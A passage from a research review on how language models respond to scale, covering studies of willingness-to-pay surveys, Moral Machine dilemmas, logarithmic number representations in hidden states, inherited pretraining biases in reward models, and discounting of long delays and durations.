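|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.27 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.27 | 1.48 | both above $3,000 |
| People surveyed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The largest increase in the table is 48% for 25 times the area, an exponent of about 0.12. The other ratios give exponents below 0.1, in the same range as those from the survey about birds and oil ponds. The models with the best results in the experiment were therefore about as insensitive to area as people are. Some ratios are slightly below 1, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 5 still passed the region test because the official scores used the ten tax levels, not the fitted curves.

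This needn't be a mistake. A family may get most of the benefit from clean water near its home, and an adviser should take that into account. But distance alone doesn't fully explain the numbers. Claude Sonnet 5 valued a one-level improvement at $1,155 in the household's own watershed, $462 in a distant watershed of the same size, and $1,463 in the whole region. Adding about 24 watersheds' worth of distant rivers to the local one therefore added only $308, less than the value of one distant watershed on its own. The standard errors are $50 to $120, so the $308 is imprecise, but 24 watersheds at $462 each would have added about $11,000. A household earning $75,000 could hardly pay that much, so it is reasonable for additional watersheds to add somewhat less. An add-up test, like the one proposed for the bird survey, could show whether the model's other answers are consistent with so large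 a drop, but Alexander and Kling didn't include one.

They also suggest that a model may apply a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. A model using such a rule would pass most of their tests without weighing the policy at all, and it would value the region about the same as the home watershed, much as the table shows. The rule can't fully explain the results, because the newest models' values rose by 1.0% to 2.2% for each 1% rise in income, while a fixed share would give exactly 1%. Models may also have learned what a good answer looks like from research on such surveys. Either way, the tests would not easily distinguish a learned rule from a real response to quantity.

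Some of the passes are also weaker evidence than they seem. The highest tax was $3,000, and many policies still had majority support at that price, especially at an income of $200,000. If only the larger good has majority support at $3,000, the model passes, but the votes don't show how much more it values that good. If both goods do, the comparison isn't scored. With ten votes at each price, single results are also noisy. The votes on watersheds and on the region at $75,000 came from rounds a week apart, and the companies could have changed the two newest models in that time without renaming them. The verdicts were the same at $35,000, where all the votes came from one round.

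### A yes-or-no vote and a stated maximum

In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest annual tax worth paying for each of the nine policies, for a household earning $100,000. Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet both models voted for taxes of $3,000 in most or all cases, even though the household in those votes had less money.

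One of the two answers must be wrong as advice, more likely the votes. A model with a habit of answering yes would vote yes equally often whatever the price. The prompt always listed No before Yes, and Alexander and Kling plan to swap the order to see whether the votes change. People are inconsistent in the same direction. In the oil-spill survey, many more people accepted a price of $1,000 than named a figure that high.

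The stated amounts also depended on whether the models could reason before giving a figure. With reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were 2.8 times as large and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as large. These are bigger changes than either of the newest models showed when the area of clean water grew 25-fold. If a model scored plans in dollars, the format of the question could therefore affect its scores more than the size of the plan. The newest models' values were also about four and six times as high as those of the people in the original survey, though matching people's values would not prove the models right.

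### The number of lives in Moral Machine dilemmas

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid a fatal crash. The groups differ in traits such as age, sex and species, and one often has more members than the other. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 5,000 to 10,000 of these dilemmas to 75 models and variants of models, using a version of the experiment adapted for language models two years earlier.

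For each of nine factors, the analysis measures how much the chance of being spared changes, on average, when only that factor changes. One factor is whether a group has more or fewer characters. Its effect would range from zero for a model that ignored group size to the maximum for a model that always spared the larger group.

Takemoto combined the nine effects into one distance between a model and the human average. Larger models were closer to people, by about 21% for each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially among smaller models.

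This result doesn't show that larger models respond better to the number of lives, though it is sometimes a reason for optimism about moral judgment in general. The main results cover only the combined distance from people across nine factors, and the effect of each factor is in a separate online table. A model that differs from people by 0.3 on the number of lives and matches them on the other eight factors is as far from them overall as a model that differs by 0.1 on all nine. A model could therefore move closer to people overall while its response to the number of lives got worse.

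Similarity to people is also an odd measure of scope sensitivity. People in the original experiment did not always spare the larger group, so a model that always did would be rated less similar to them. The factor also has only two settings, more and fewer, so it can't show how a model's choices change as the numbers grow.

### One human against many animals

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked models to choose between saving one human and saving several dogs or pigs. The models nearly always saved the human, even against the larger groups of animals. Their preference for humans was much stronger than that of adults or children who faced the same choices.

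If a model picks the human every time, its choices don't respond to the number of animals. The model might value one human more than all the animals in the largest tested group combined, in which case a big enough group would change its answer. Or it might hold that no number of animals can outweigh a human, as a strict opponent of adding up smaller claims might. Choices within the tested range can't distinguish these two possibilities, but a choice between one human and a billion pigs might.

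The exchange-rate experiments seem to conflict with this result, since most of the newer models ranked saving 60 animals of some species, such as orcas, above saving one human. The difference could come from the newer models or from the choice of species, because saving 60 orcas does more for the survival of their species than saving 60 pigs does. The rankings also come from utilities fitted to many comparisons, and a model might answer differently if asked to choose only between the one human and the 60 animals.

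### Billions, trillions and the choice of unit

No model in these experiments was asked to weigh billions of people or animals, or to say how much better a large future population would be than a small one. The closest evidence concerns very large sums of money. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 models questions about the environment, including how much to invest in preserving ecosystems. The same model's answers could differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether it was asked how many billions or how many trillions to invest.

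In an invented example, a model asked to value the same ecosystems answers 500 when the unit is billions of euros and 50 when it is trillions. The second value is 100 times the first, although only the wording changed. This violates the requirement that equivalent descriptions get the same answer. The model may be choosing a number that looks reasonable in front of the unit, with little regard for the unit's size.

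Kunkel and colleagues caution that the questions may have been unclear, that models may handle large numerical values poorly, and that nobody knows the true figure. One disputed estimate puts the value that people get from fresh water at about $58 trillion. The models also had to reply with a single number and no explanation. The questions were in German, in which *Billion* means an English trillion, and a model trained mostly on English text could plausibly confuse the two.

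Uncertainty about the true figure can explain why different models disagree, but it doesn't explain well why one model would give two very different figures. A similar error would be easy to miss in a model judging populations, because each answer might seem sensible by itself. Testers could look for it by writing the same population in billions, in millions and in digits, and checking whether the model's judgment of its value changes.

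## Where would a model's insensitivity to large numbers come from?

A model that rates winning £12 hardly higher than winning 20 pence may have learned to do so from people, either from their writing in pretraining (the first stage of training) or from their feedback in post-training (the later stage). If models copy people's judgments, they should be insensitive to quantity in the same cases as people, and training them on more sensitive judgments should help.

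Alternatively, a model may represent large numbers so close together that it can't use the difference between them. It would then be insensitive to differences between large quantities of anything, even in tasks that have nothing to do with value, and showing it several quantities at once wouldn't help much.

The insensitivity may also come from asking about one amount at a time, which gives a model nothing to compare it with. If so, its ratings should become steeper when it sees other amounts. This explanation has the most direct support, because two models' ratings became nearly proportional when Marks and Vollberg showed them all the amounts together. But it doesn't explain why ratings are so flat when a model sees only one amount at a time. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the model then relies on links between outcomes and feelings that it learned in training, and that it calculates when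 it can compare amounts. Those links could have come from either human judgments or compressed numbers.

### How models space the numbers from 1 to 1,000

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every piece of the text into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examined the hidden states of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli put 26 whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity" and measured the distance between the hidden states for each of the 325 pairs.

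If a model spaces numbers linearly, the distance should grow with the difference between them, so 1,000 should be 100 times as far from 100 as 10 is from 1. If the spacing is logarithmic, only the ratio matters, and those two distances should be equal. Cacioli also fitted a curve that covers the cases in between:

distance = a + b × |n<sub>1</sub><sup>β</sup> − n<sub>2</sub><sup>β</sup>|

An exponent β of 1 means linear spacing, and the spacing becomes logarithmic as β approaches 0. The fitted value was about 0.01. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 16 later layers of both models. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances, while linear spacing explained 14% to 32%. A third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, also had an exponent of 0.01, though the logarithm fitted less closely. In Llama and Mistral, durations from a second to a year and distances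 from a metre to 1,000 kilometres gave similar results.

Cacioli's explanation is based on how often numbers appear in text. In 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, the frequency of whole numbers up to 1,000 fell roughly as n<sup>−0.77</sup>, so a number ten times as large appeared about a sixth as often. A system with limited capacity does best when it distinguishes most finely among the values it encounters most often. With frequencies like these, that produces roughly logarithmic spacing. The spacing was just as strong in a base model, which has only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on human feedback. But Cacioli didn't train a model on text with different number frequencies, so the link between the frequencies and the spacing is only a correlation.

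This experiment tested no numbers above 1,000. If the spacing stayed logarithmic, 10 billion would be more than twice as far from 1,000 as 1,000 is from 1, so the model would have no trouble distinguishing 10 billion from 1,000. But the spacing might break down for numbers that are rare in text.

### Logarithmic, linear or digit by digit?

Evidence that models encode numbers linearly is mostly compatible with logarithmic spacing. Cacioli discusses a study by Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025), who concluded that the encoding is linear after finding that a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state could recover a number's value. But a weighted sum can recover values fairly well from any smooth scale, and a logarithmic curve looks straight over a narrow range. Between 900 and 1,000, it departs from a straight line by only about 1% of its rise.

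Whether a model's numbers appear to be spaced linearly or logarithmically also depends on the method used. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, projected each of six models' hidden states onto a single line in two ways. Principal component analysis picks the line along which the states vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares picks the line that best matches those values, which makes it more likely to find linear spacing. Each time the numbers grow tenfold, the gaps between them should also grow tenfold on a linear scale and stay the same on a logarithmic one. With principal component analysis, the gaps changed by a factor of 0.5 to 1.3, depending on the model. With partial least squares, the factor ranged from about 1.2 to 15. Results for individual models can also be unreliable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the line from principal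 component analysis hardly kept the numbers in order.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that probes recovered the difference between two lengths in metric units from a base model's hidden states much more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.

Levy and Geva (2025) found that models store each digit of a number separately, with the ten digits arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found wave-like patterns in the representations that a model starts from, before its layers process them. These patterns were almost the same in different families of models. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for example, identifies the last digit. Cacioli's main results, however, come from later layers. A hidden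 state with thousands of entries also has room for both the exact digits and the rough size.

Cacioli found that logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, while the number of digits explained only 8% to 15%. That suggests size affects the overall spacing more than the number of digits does. It doesn't show that the individual digits are missing, because numbers with different digits, such as 47 and 83, can have the same number of them. Cacioli didn't test for waves, because the plan was to do so only if the other curves fitted badly, and they didn't.

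### Compressed numbers and the answers models give

Logarithmic spacing needn't distort a model's judgments. A slide rule has logarithmic scales and still multiplies correctly. Any distortion depends on how the rest of the model uses the representation, and Cacioli's results suggest that this varies a lot between models with the same spacing.

The models had to pick the larger quantity from pairs of expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Cacioli used the answers to estimate a Weber fraction, the smallest relative difference at which someone can reliably tell two quantities apart. For people, it is usually between 0.10 and 0.25.

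| Model | Exponent of the spacing | Correct comparisons | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.01 | 78.5% | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 83.9% | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 74.8% | 0.53 |

The estimates are imprecise (Qwen's could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.5), but Mistral's errors also had a different pattern, depending more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. When Mistral compared numbers written in digits, such as 47 and 83, it got only 50% right because it chose by position. But in another of Cacioli's tests with written digits, both Llama and Mistral were almost always right, so Mistral's failure may have come from the prompt.

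Llama and Mistral also did no better than chance at comparing durations and distances, even though their spacing was logarithmic for both. The questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit in this situation but didn't run that version.

The layers with the clearest logarithmic spacing weren't the ones that most affected Llama's answers. Cacioli pushed hidden states in the direction that corresponds to larger numbers and measured how much the answers changed. The push had 4.1 times the effect of a random push in layer 5, where the spacing was weaker, but only 1.2 times in layer 23, where it was strongest. In Mistral the contrast was much smaller, 2.9 times against 2.3. Even in Llama's layer 5 the answers moved by less than three percentage points, and later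 layers might use size in a way that a push in one direction can't reveal. Still, clear spacing in a layer is poor evidence that the model relies on that spacing.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap between what a model's hidden states contain and what it answers. They asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10<sup>2</sup> and 580. A simple classifier that read the hidden states picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the seven small models themselves were right only 50% to 70% of the time. The small models had mostly not learned to use the information in their hidden states. Training on such comparisons raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and GPT-4.1 scored 94% without this training.

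These weaknesses are real but too small to explain flat value judgments. Yuchi and colleagues recovered numbers in scientific papers from one model's hidden states with a typical error of 19%, which is far too small to make 200,000 birds look like 2,000. In the survey on water quality, the two newest models' values rose at least in proportion to household income but barely responded to the area of clean water. A general compression of numbers should have flattened both responses. When GPT-5 nano rated a list of amounts, it usually copied them, so it clearly had the numbers available. Compression might still matter for billions and trillions, where nobody has run tests like Cacioli's.

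### Flat ratings before post-training

If post-training caused the insensitivity, a base model shouldn't have it. Marks and Vollberg tested one base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Because a base model only continues text, they gave it prompts that stopped where a rating should come. Its ratings had a curvature exponent of about 0.07. On the fitted curve for gains, the rating rises from about 33 out of 50 for 20 pence to about 44 for £12.

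Strong compression can therefore appear without post-training, at least in this model. Marks and Vollberg treat the result as preliminary, partly because they used older prompts that lacked some spaces between sentences and didn't state the 50% chance of winning. The provider then withdrew the model, so they couldn't repeat the test with corrected prompts. The model had learned from human text, presumably represented numbers in compressed form, and rated each amount without seeing the others, so its flat ratings fit all three explanations.

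Like most of the other models, it rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the cause could be language itself. Positive words are more common than negative ones, even though bad events usually affect people more. If so, the model learned how people write about winning and losing rather than how much they care. The same could happen with quantity. A person who wins £10 and a person who wins £10,000 might both write that they are delighted, and a model could learn from such sentences to rate the two wins about equally, even if neither writer would ever confuse the two sums.

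Mazeika and colleagues offer indirect evidence that pretraining shapes values. They found that the utilities of different models were more alike when the models scored higher on a test of general knowledge. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data cause the similarity, but they didn't test this. Similar post-training or a better understanding of the outcomes could have the same effect. Two models' utilities could also be similar across a broad mix of outcomes and still differ on how much better it is to cure 10 billion people than 1,000.

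### What survives training on human preferences

Developers often use human feedback through a reward model, which scores an assistant's answers during training. They build the reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. If this training replaced whatever values the original model had, two reward models trained on the same choices should have the same values.

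Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models keep some of the value biases of the base models they are built on. They used ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models, to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version. Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the base models. They also trained their own reward models on identical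 data, and the difference was surprisingly persistent.

When Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size. This seems to conflict with the idea that larger models converge, but both findings could be true, since models can become more alike overall while a particular difference between them widens. So we can't assume that all large models would respond to quantity in the same way just because their utilities correlate.

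An experiment on cognitive biases supports the same conclusion as the one on reward models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each other's instruction datasets as well as their own, with three runs per combination. They then measured 32 biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained gave the same result. However, the study compared overall patterns of bias and didn't isolate scope insensitivity.

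Earlier work seemed to show that post-training was the cause. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three human-like biases were stronger in models trained to follow instructions, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One way to reconcile the results is that a base model often can't do the task well enough to reveal its biases. For example, the base version of Llama that Cacioli tested had the same spacing of numbers as the post-trained version, but it scored 50% on comparisons because it couldn't follow the instruction. Post-training may bring out an existing tendency, and may also strengthen it.

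Insensitivity from pretraining could therefore plausibly survive later training on human preferences. But none of these experiments tested whether models inherit the insensitivity from people, which would require changing how strongly the training judgments respond to quantity and checking whether the model changes too. The only evidence for inheritance is currently one base model and a resemblance between models' answers and people's. That resemblance depends on which human answers we use, since the models' exponents for separate ratings are similar to those from surveys about birds and wilderness but far below the 0.88 estimated from people's choices about money.

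### Would human verdicts pass on human insensitivity?

Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly is a representative group of people who meet to settle a public question. In the simulation, Llama 3.3 70B played six Americans for each question, with ages, occupations, incomes and other details taken from census data, and each voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers instructed the simulated citizens to take their personal biases into account. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each outcome as often as the citizens had. On questions held back from training, its agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

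So it is fairly easy to move a small model's choices towards a set of votes. But the test was not very demanding, because the questions all came from one list of 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average, so the model had almost certainly trained on every outcome in the test. Mazeika and colleagues report no test of whether the model's response to quantity changed. If it did become less sensitive, the insensitivity would have come from Llama 3.3's simulation of how Americans vote. The simulated citizens also didn't discuss questions before deciding, as real assemblies do, and discussion might make people pay more attention to the numbers.

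If developers did the same with real people's votes, choices between different numbers of cures for the same disease would teach a model only that more is better, since nearly everyone would vote for the larger number. With six voters per question, a clear preference and an overwhelming one can both produce a 6–0 vote.

A model could learn the insensitivity from people's votes between different goods. People might choose between a new hospital and saving birds, with 2,000 birds in some questions and 200,000 in others. If the share who choose the birds hardly changes, a model that learns to match the votes will also learn that the number of birds hardly matters. Separate ratings and payments would teach the insensitivity even more directly. A model that learned to reproduce the average payments in the oil pond survey would have an exponent of about 0.02, however accurately it represented the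 numbers.

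## How do models weigh very long durations?

A plan's benefits may come late, like a cure that reaches patients in 500 years, or last a long time, like a treaty that prevents war for 500 years. Anyone judging such a plan needs a view about both delay and duration. Researchers have often asked models about delay, but almost always about sums of money delayed by a few weeks to a few years.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

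A discount function is the rule by which a benefit counts for less the later it comes. Exponential discounting takes off the same percentage every year, so a benefit after *t* years has the weight

w(t) = e<sup>−rt</sup>

where *r* is the yearly rate. A judge that follows this rule never changes its mind merely because time has passed. At a rate of 8.1%, it prefers 100 cures now to 108 cures in a year, and it also prefers 100 cures in 50 years to 108 cures in 51. According to *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013), only exponential discounting at a constant rate is consistent over time in this way, given a standard assumption about markets.

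Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight

w(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

and takes off a smaller percentage each year as the benefit moves further away. With *k* at 0.1 a year, the first year of delay costs 9% of the value, and the 51st costs less than 2%. This judge also prefers 100 cures now to 108 in a year, but it prefers 108 cures in 51 years to 100 in 50. If it waits 50 years and considers the same choice again, it will reverse its decision. People's choices generally fit a hyperbolic curve better than an exponential one, as *The additive property of the inconsistency degree in intertemporal decision making* (2010) notes.

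### Discounting money and discounting lives

It makes sense to prefer $1,000 now to $1,000 in five years, because the money can earn interest in the meantime. People may also be richer later, so an extra dollar will do less for them. Neither reason implies that later people matter less. Economists keep these reasons apart with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, whose framework *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (2018) applies to future generations:

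r = δ + γg

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, γ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. If δ is 0, γ is 1 and *g* is 2%, an extra dollar of consumption in 100 years has a weight of about 0.14, even though the recipient's welfare counts fully. Relief from a painful disease doesn't lose value in this way, because a rich patient's pain is as bad as a poor patient's. A judge can therefore consistently discount money steeply without discounting lives.

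The ethical dispute is mostly about δ. The main argument for setting it at zero is that pain in the year 3000 will hurt as much as pain today. Even at 1% a year, one death now counts as much as about 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now, and at 3% it counts as much as nearly 7 trillion.

*Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) found, in four experiments with 4,698 people, that participants felt less empathy for someone who would suffer in the future than for someone suffering now, even though they predicted that the pain would be the same. Imagining another person's future suffering also led them to place more value on the welfare of future generations. These results suggest that people's preferences about the future may depend on how vividly they imagine it, which complicates some economists' view that public discount rates should follow the preferences people actually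 show.

*Eigenism* (2026) defends caring more about the near future by tying concern to connectedness, which fades as information is lost from one generation to the next. On this view, the needs of people alive today count as more than "tie-breakers" against the interests of the trillions who might live later. But connectedness doesn't depend only on time. We may share less with an isolated community today than with our own descendants in 200 years, and it would be hard to justify giving that community's pain less weight.

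The case is stronger for discounting future benefits because the people who would receive them may never exist. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, a benefit planned for 1,000 years from now would have a 37% chance of reaching anyone. Discounting for that probability still gives every life that does exist the same value.

Governments have to choose a discount rate for projects such as dams and nuclear waste stores. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) warns that a constant rate can make a project look worthless even if it brings large benefits to future generations. Britain and France use a rate that declines over time for very long projects, according to *An Intergenerational Issue* (2022).

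Uncertainty about the right discount rate can justify using a rate that declines over time, an argument that economists associate with Martin Weitzman. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A benefit 100 years away then gets a weight of 0.37 at the lower rate and 0.0009 at the higher one. The average is about 0.18, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. The further ahead the benefit is, the closer that single rate gets to 1%. In the same way, a judge that averaged over ethical theories and gave a 10% chance to counting later lives fully would always give those lives a weight of at least 0.1.

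### $1,000 now or more later

Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the choices and found the later sum at which a model would be equally likely to choose either option. If that sum is $1,500 for a five-year delay, for example, the model gives money five years away a weight of 0.67. They left out models whose choices didn't produce a consistent discount curve.

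A hyperbolic function fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, and an exponential one fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit tended to be closer for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. But a hyperbolic curve with a large *k* falls very quickly at first, so the shape alone is not enough to support Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on future value.

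We can also learn very little about centuries from these results. Two invented curves both give a benefit five years away a weight of 0.67. One is hyperbolic, with *k* at 0.1 a year, and the other is exponential, at 8.1% a year. Their weights never differ by more than 0.02 over those five years. The table compares the curves over longer periods. Its last two columns give the total weight, in undiscounted years, of a benefit that starts now and lasts until the date in the first column.

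| Years from now | Hyperbolic weight | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic total | Exponential total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 24 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 6 × 10<sup>−36</sup> | 46 | 12 |
| 1 million | 0.00001 | below 10<sup>−35,000</sup> | 115 | 12 |

To give up $1,000 now, the hyperbolic judge would want $101,000 in 1,000 years, and the exponential judge would want more than 10<sup>38</sup> dollars. The experiment couldn't have measured either weight, because its largest offer was only 30 times the immediate sum.

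Both curves have strange implications for benefits and harms that last. The exponential judge counts 1,000 years of suffering as hardly worse than 100, since both come to about 12 years after discounting. The hyperbolic judge's total grows slowly, so a million years of a benefit is worth only about 28 times as much as five years. But the total has no limit, so if time never ended, this judge would prefer a tiny permanent improvement to any temporary benefit of limited size, even if the improvement didn't begin for a million years.

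Evidence also conflicts on which discount curve fits models better. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models, unlike people, discount exponentially, but that, like people, they discount large sums less steeply than small ones (the magnitude effect). If models do show this effect, a discount function measured with $1,000 needn't apply to $1 billion, let alone to a billion lives.

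*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested longer delays, offering models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 in one month to 50 years. Only three of the nine models passed a preliminary check, which required them to value the money less as the delay grew and to prefer some money to none. All three discounted more steeply than people do. But the models tested are several generations old, and 50 years is short compared with the future of a civilisation.

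### Patient and impatient answers from the same model

More recent models look far more patient on a standard questionnaire. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, a Gemini model and a Claude model 27 choices such as $31 today or $85 in a week. The models' discount rates (*k*) ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0025 per day, compared with 0.013 for people. A delayed payment loses half its value after 77 days at the human rate and after 625 days at the lowest model rate.

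This patience is only relative. A *k* of 0.0016 a day is about 0.58 a year, nearly six times the rate behind the hyperbolic curve in the table. If that rate held for a century, a benefit 100 years away would count for less than 2% of what it would count for today.

The patience also disappeared when Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the method. For each question, they searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model would switch its choice. The smaller Qwen3's switching points implied an average *k* of 0.076, about 30 times its value from the questionnaire and well above the human one. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, they found a switching point for only 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 without reasoning. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. For the larger Qwen3, reasoning instead raised the number of switching points from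 8 to 12.

In another experiment, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts stated a time horizon, after which results would not count. When the horizon was one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose it every time. A newer version of the small Qwen3 chose it about half the time, mostly by picking whichever option came first.

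GPT-5.4's answers became less stable at the longest horizons. At a horizon of 10 years, it always made the same choice whichever option came first. It did so in 90% of cases at 20 years and in 73% at 50 years, the longest horizon in this experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 98% of cases at both 20 and 50 years. Both payments can arrive within those horizons, so neither choice is necessarily a mistake, but a choice that depends on the order of the options is weak evidence of a preference.

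Rios-Sialer and colleagues included horizons of centuries when they examined Qwen3's hidden states, and found that the states were roughly ordered by the length of the horizon. When they added a fixed pattern to those states, the model's relative odds of preferring a long-term answer rose by a factor of about 3.4. A model can clearly distinguish a century from a year, but we can't infer from this how much it values a benefit a century away.

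Other experiments also make it doubtful that models have a stable rate to extrapolate:

- Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, asked 12 models to choose between about 20 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. They estimated discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, and compared each model's answers under instructions to be future-oriented and present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini shifted by close to the maximum of 0.33, and some models, including GPT-4o, shifted the wrong way.
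- *Sparks of Rationality* fitted models' choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. A sensible chooser waits more often when the extra payment grows, and less often when the delay grows. Most of the models did not show this pattern, so it would be a mistake to extend any discount function to cover them.
- *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated yearly discount rates of 171% to 195% for GPT in one group of languages and 195% to 221% in another. The second group marks the future more strongly in its grammar.

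The test by Mazyaki and colleagues uses tiny sums, but its best score, a factor of 0.95, shows how risky it can be to extrapolate to long durations. If that factor meant a constant loss of 5% a month, a benefit would keep about half its value after a year and about 2 × 10<sup>−27</sup> of it after a century.

### Future generations and centuries of suffering

No one seems to have published an experiment in which models were asked how many lives in 500 years are worth one life now, what discount rate they would apply to future cures, or how much worse it is to suffer for 1,000 years than for 100. This is a large gap, because an optimizer would need these judgments for plans that affect the distant future.

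The closest test about future generations, in *Story Imprinting* (2026), measures opinions. The paper studies whether AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, and it includes questions about long-term ethics, such as whether institutions for future generations are compatible with democracy. A second model labels each answer as longtermist or focused on the present. The longtermist label covers many claims, including that future people matter as much as present people and that expected-value reasoning works at very large scales. A model could agree with all of them and still treat 10 billion future lives as hardly better than 1 million.

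*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) comes closer to asking for amounts. It had models predict how good the results of a yes or no vote on a policy would be in each five-year period, up to 30 years ahead. This format makes any discounting visible, because someone must choose a weight for each period when adding up the scores. The same format could be extended to centuries, though predictions of a policy's effects in the year 2500 would be mostly guesswork.

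There is also little evidence about how models weigh the length of an experience. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models what payment a user should accept for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, and changed only the user's country. The average was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. With one wording, Mistral Large 3 gave the maximum of $25 for all 193 countries. Since every delay lasted an hour, the results can't show whether models treat ten hours as ten times as bad as one. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) had models choose between points in a game and avoiding pain, but its reported results vary the pain's intensity, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", not its duration.

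People tend to neglect how long pain lasts, so a model that learned from their ratings might rate 100 years and 1,000 years of suffering about equally. A model that discounted exponentially would do the same, because it would give the later centuries almost no weight. Testers could tell the two apart by giving the same century of suffering a later starting date, which would lower only the discounting model's rating.

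## How do models weigh extreme probabilities?

A plan might have a one-in-a-million chance of curing 10 billion people. On average it cures 10,000, but it will almost certainly cure nobody. To compare it with a plan that cures 1,000 people for certain, a model needs both arithmetic and an attitude to risk, meaning a view about how much certain benefit to give up for a small chance of a much larger one. Many recent models can do the arithmetic. There is much less evidence that they have a stable attitude to risk, and almost none about chances as small as one in a million.

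### A game with an infinite expected payoff

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2<sup>n</sup> dollars. Heads on the first toss therefore pays $2, heads on the second pays $4, and a first heads on the 20th toss pays about $1 million. The chance that the first heads comes on toss *n* is 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so every possible toss adds exactly one dollar to the expected payoff:

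½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

This sum has no limit, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would give everything they owned to play once. But half of all plays pay just $2, and people usually offer only a small amount.

In the 18th century, Daniel Bernoulli explained such low offers by supposing that each extra dollar matters less to a person who already has more. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm, the expected utility of the game is

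½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

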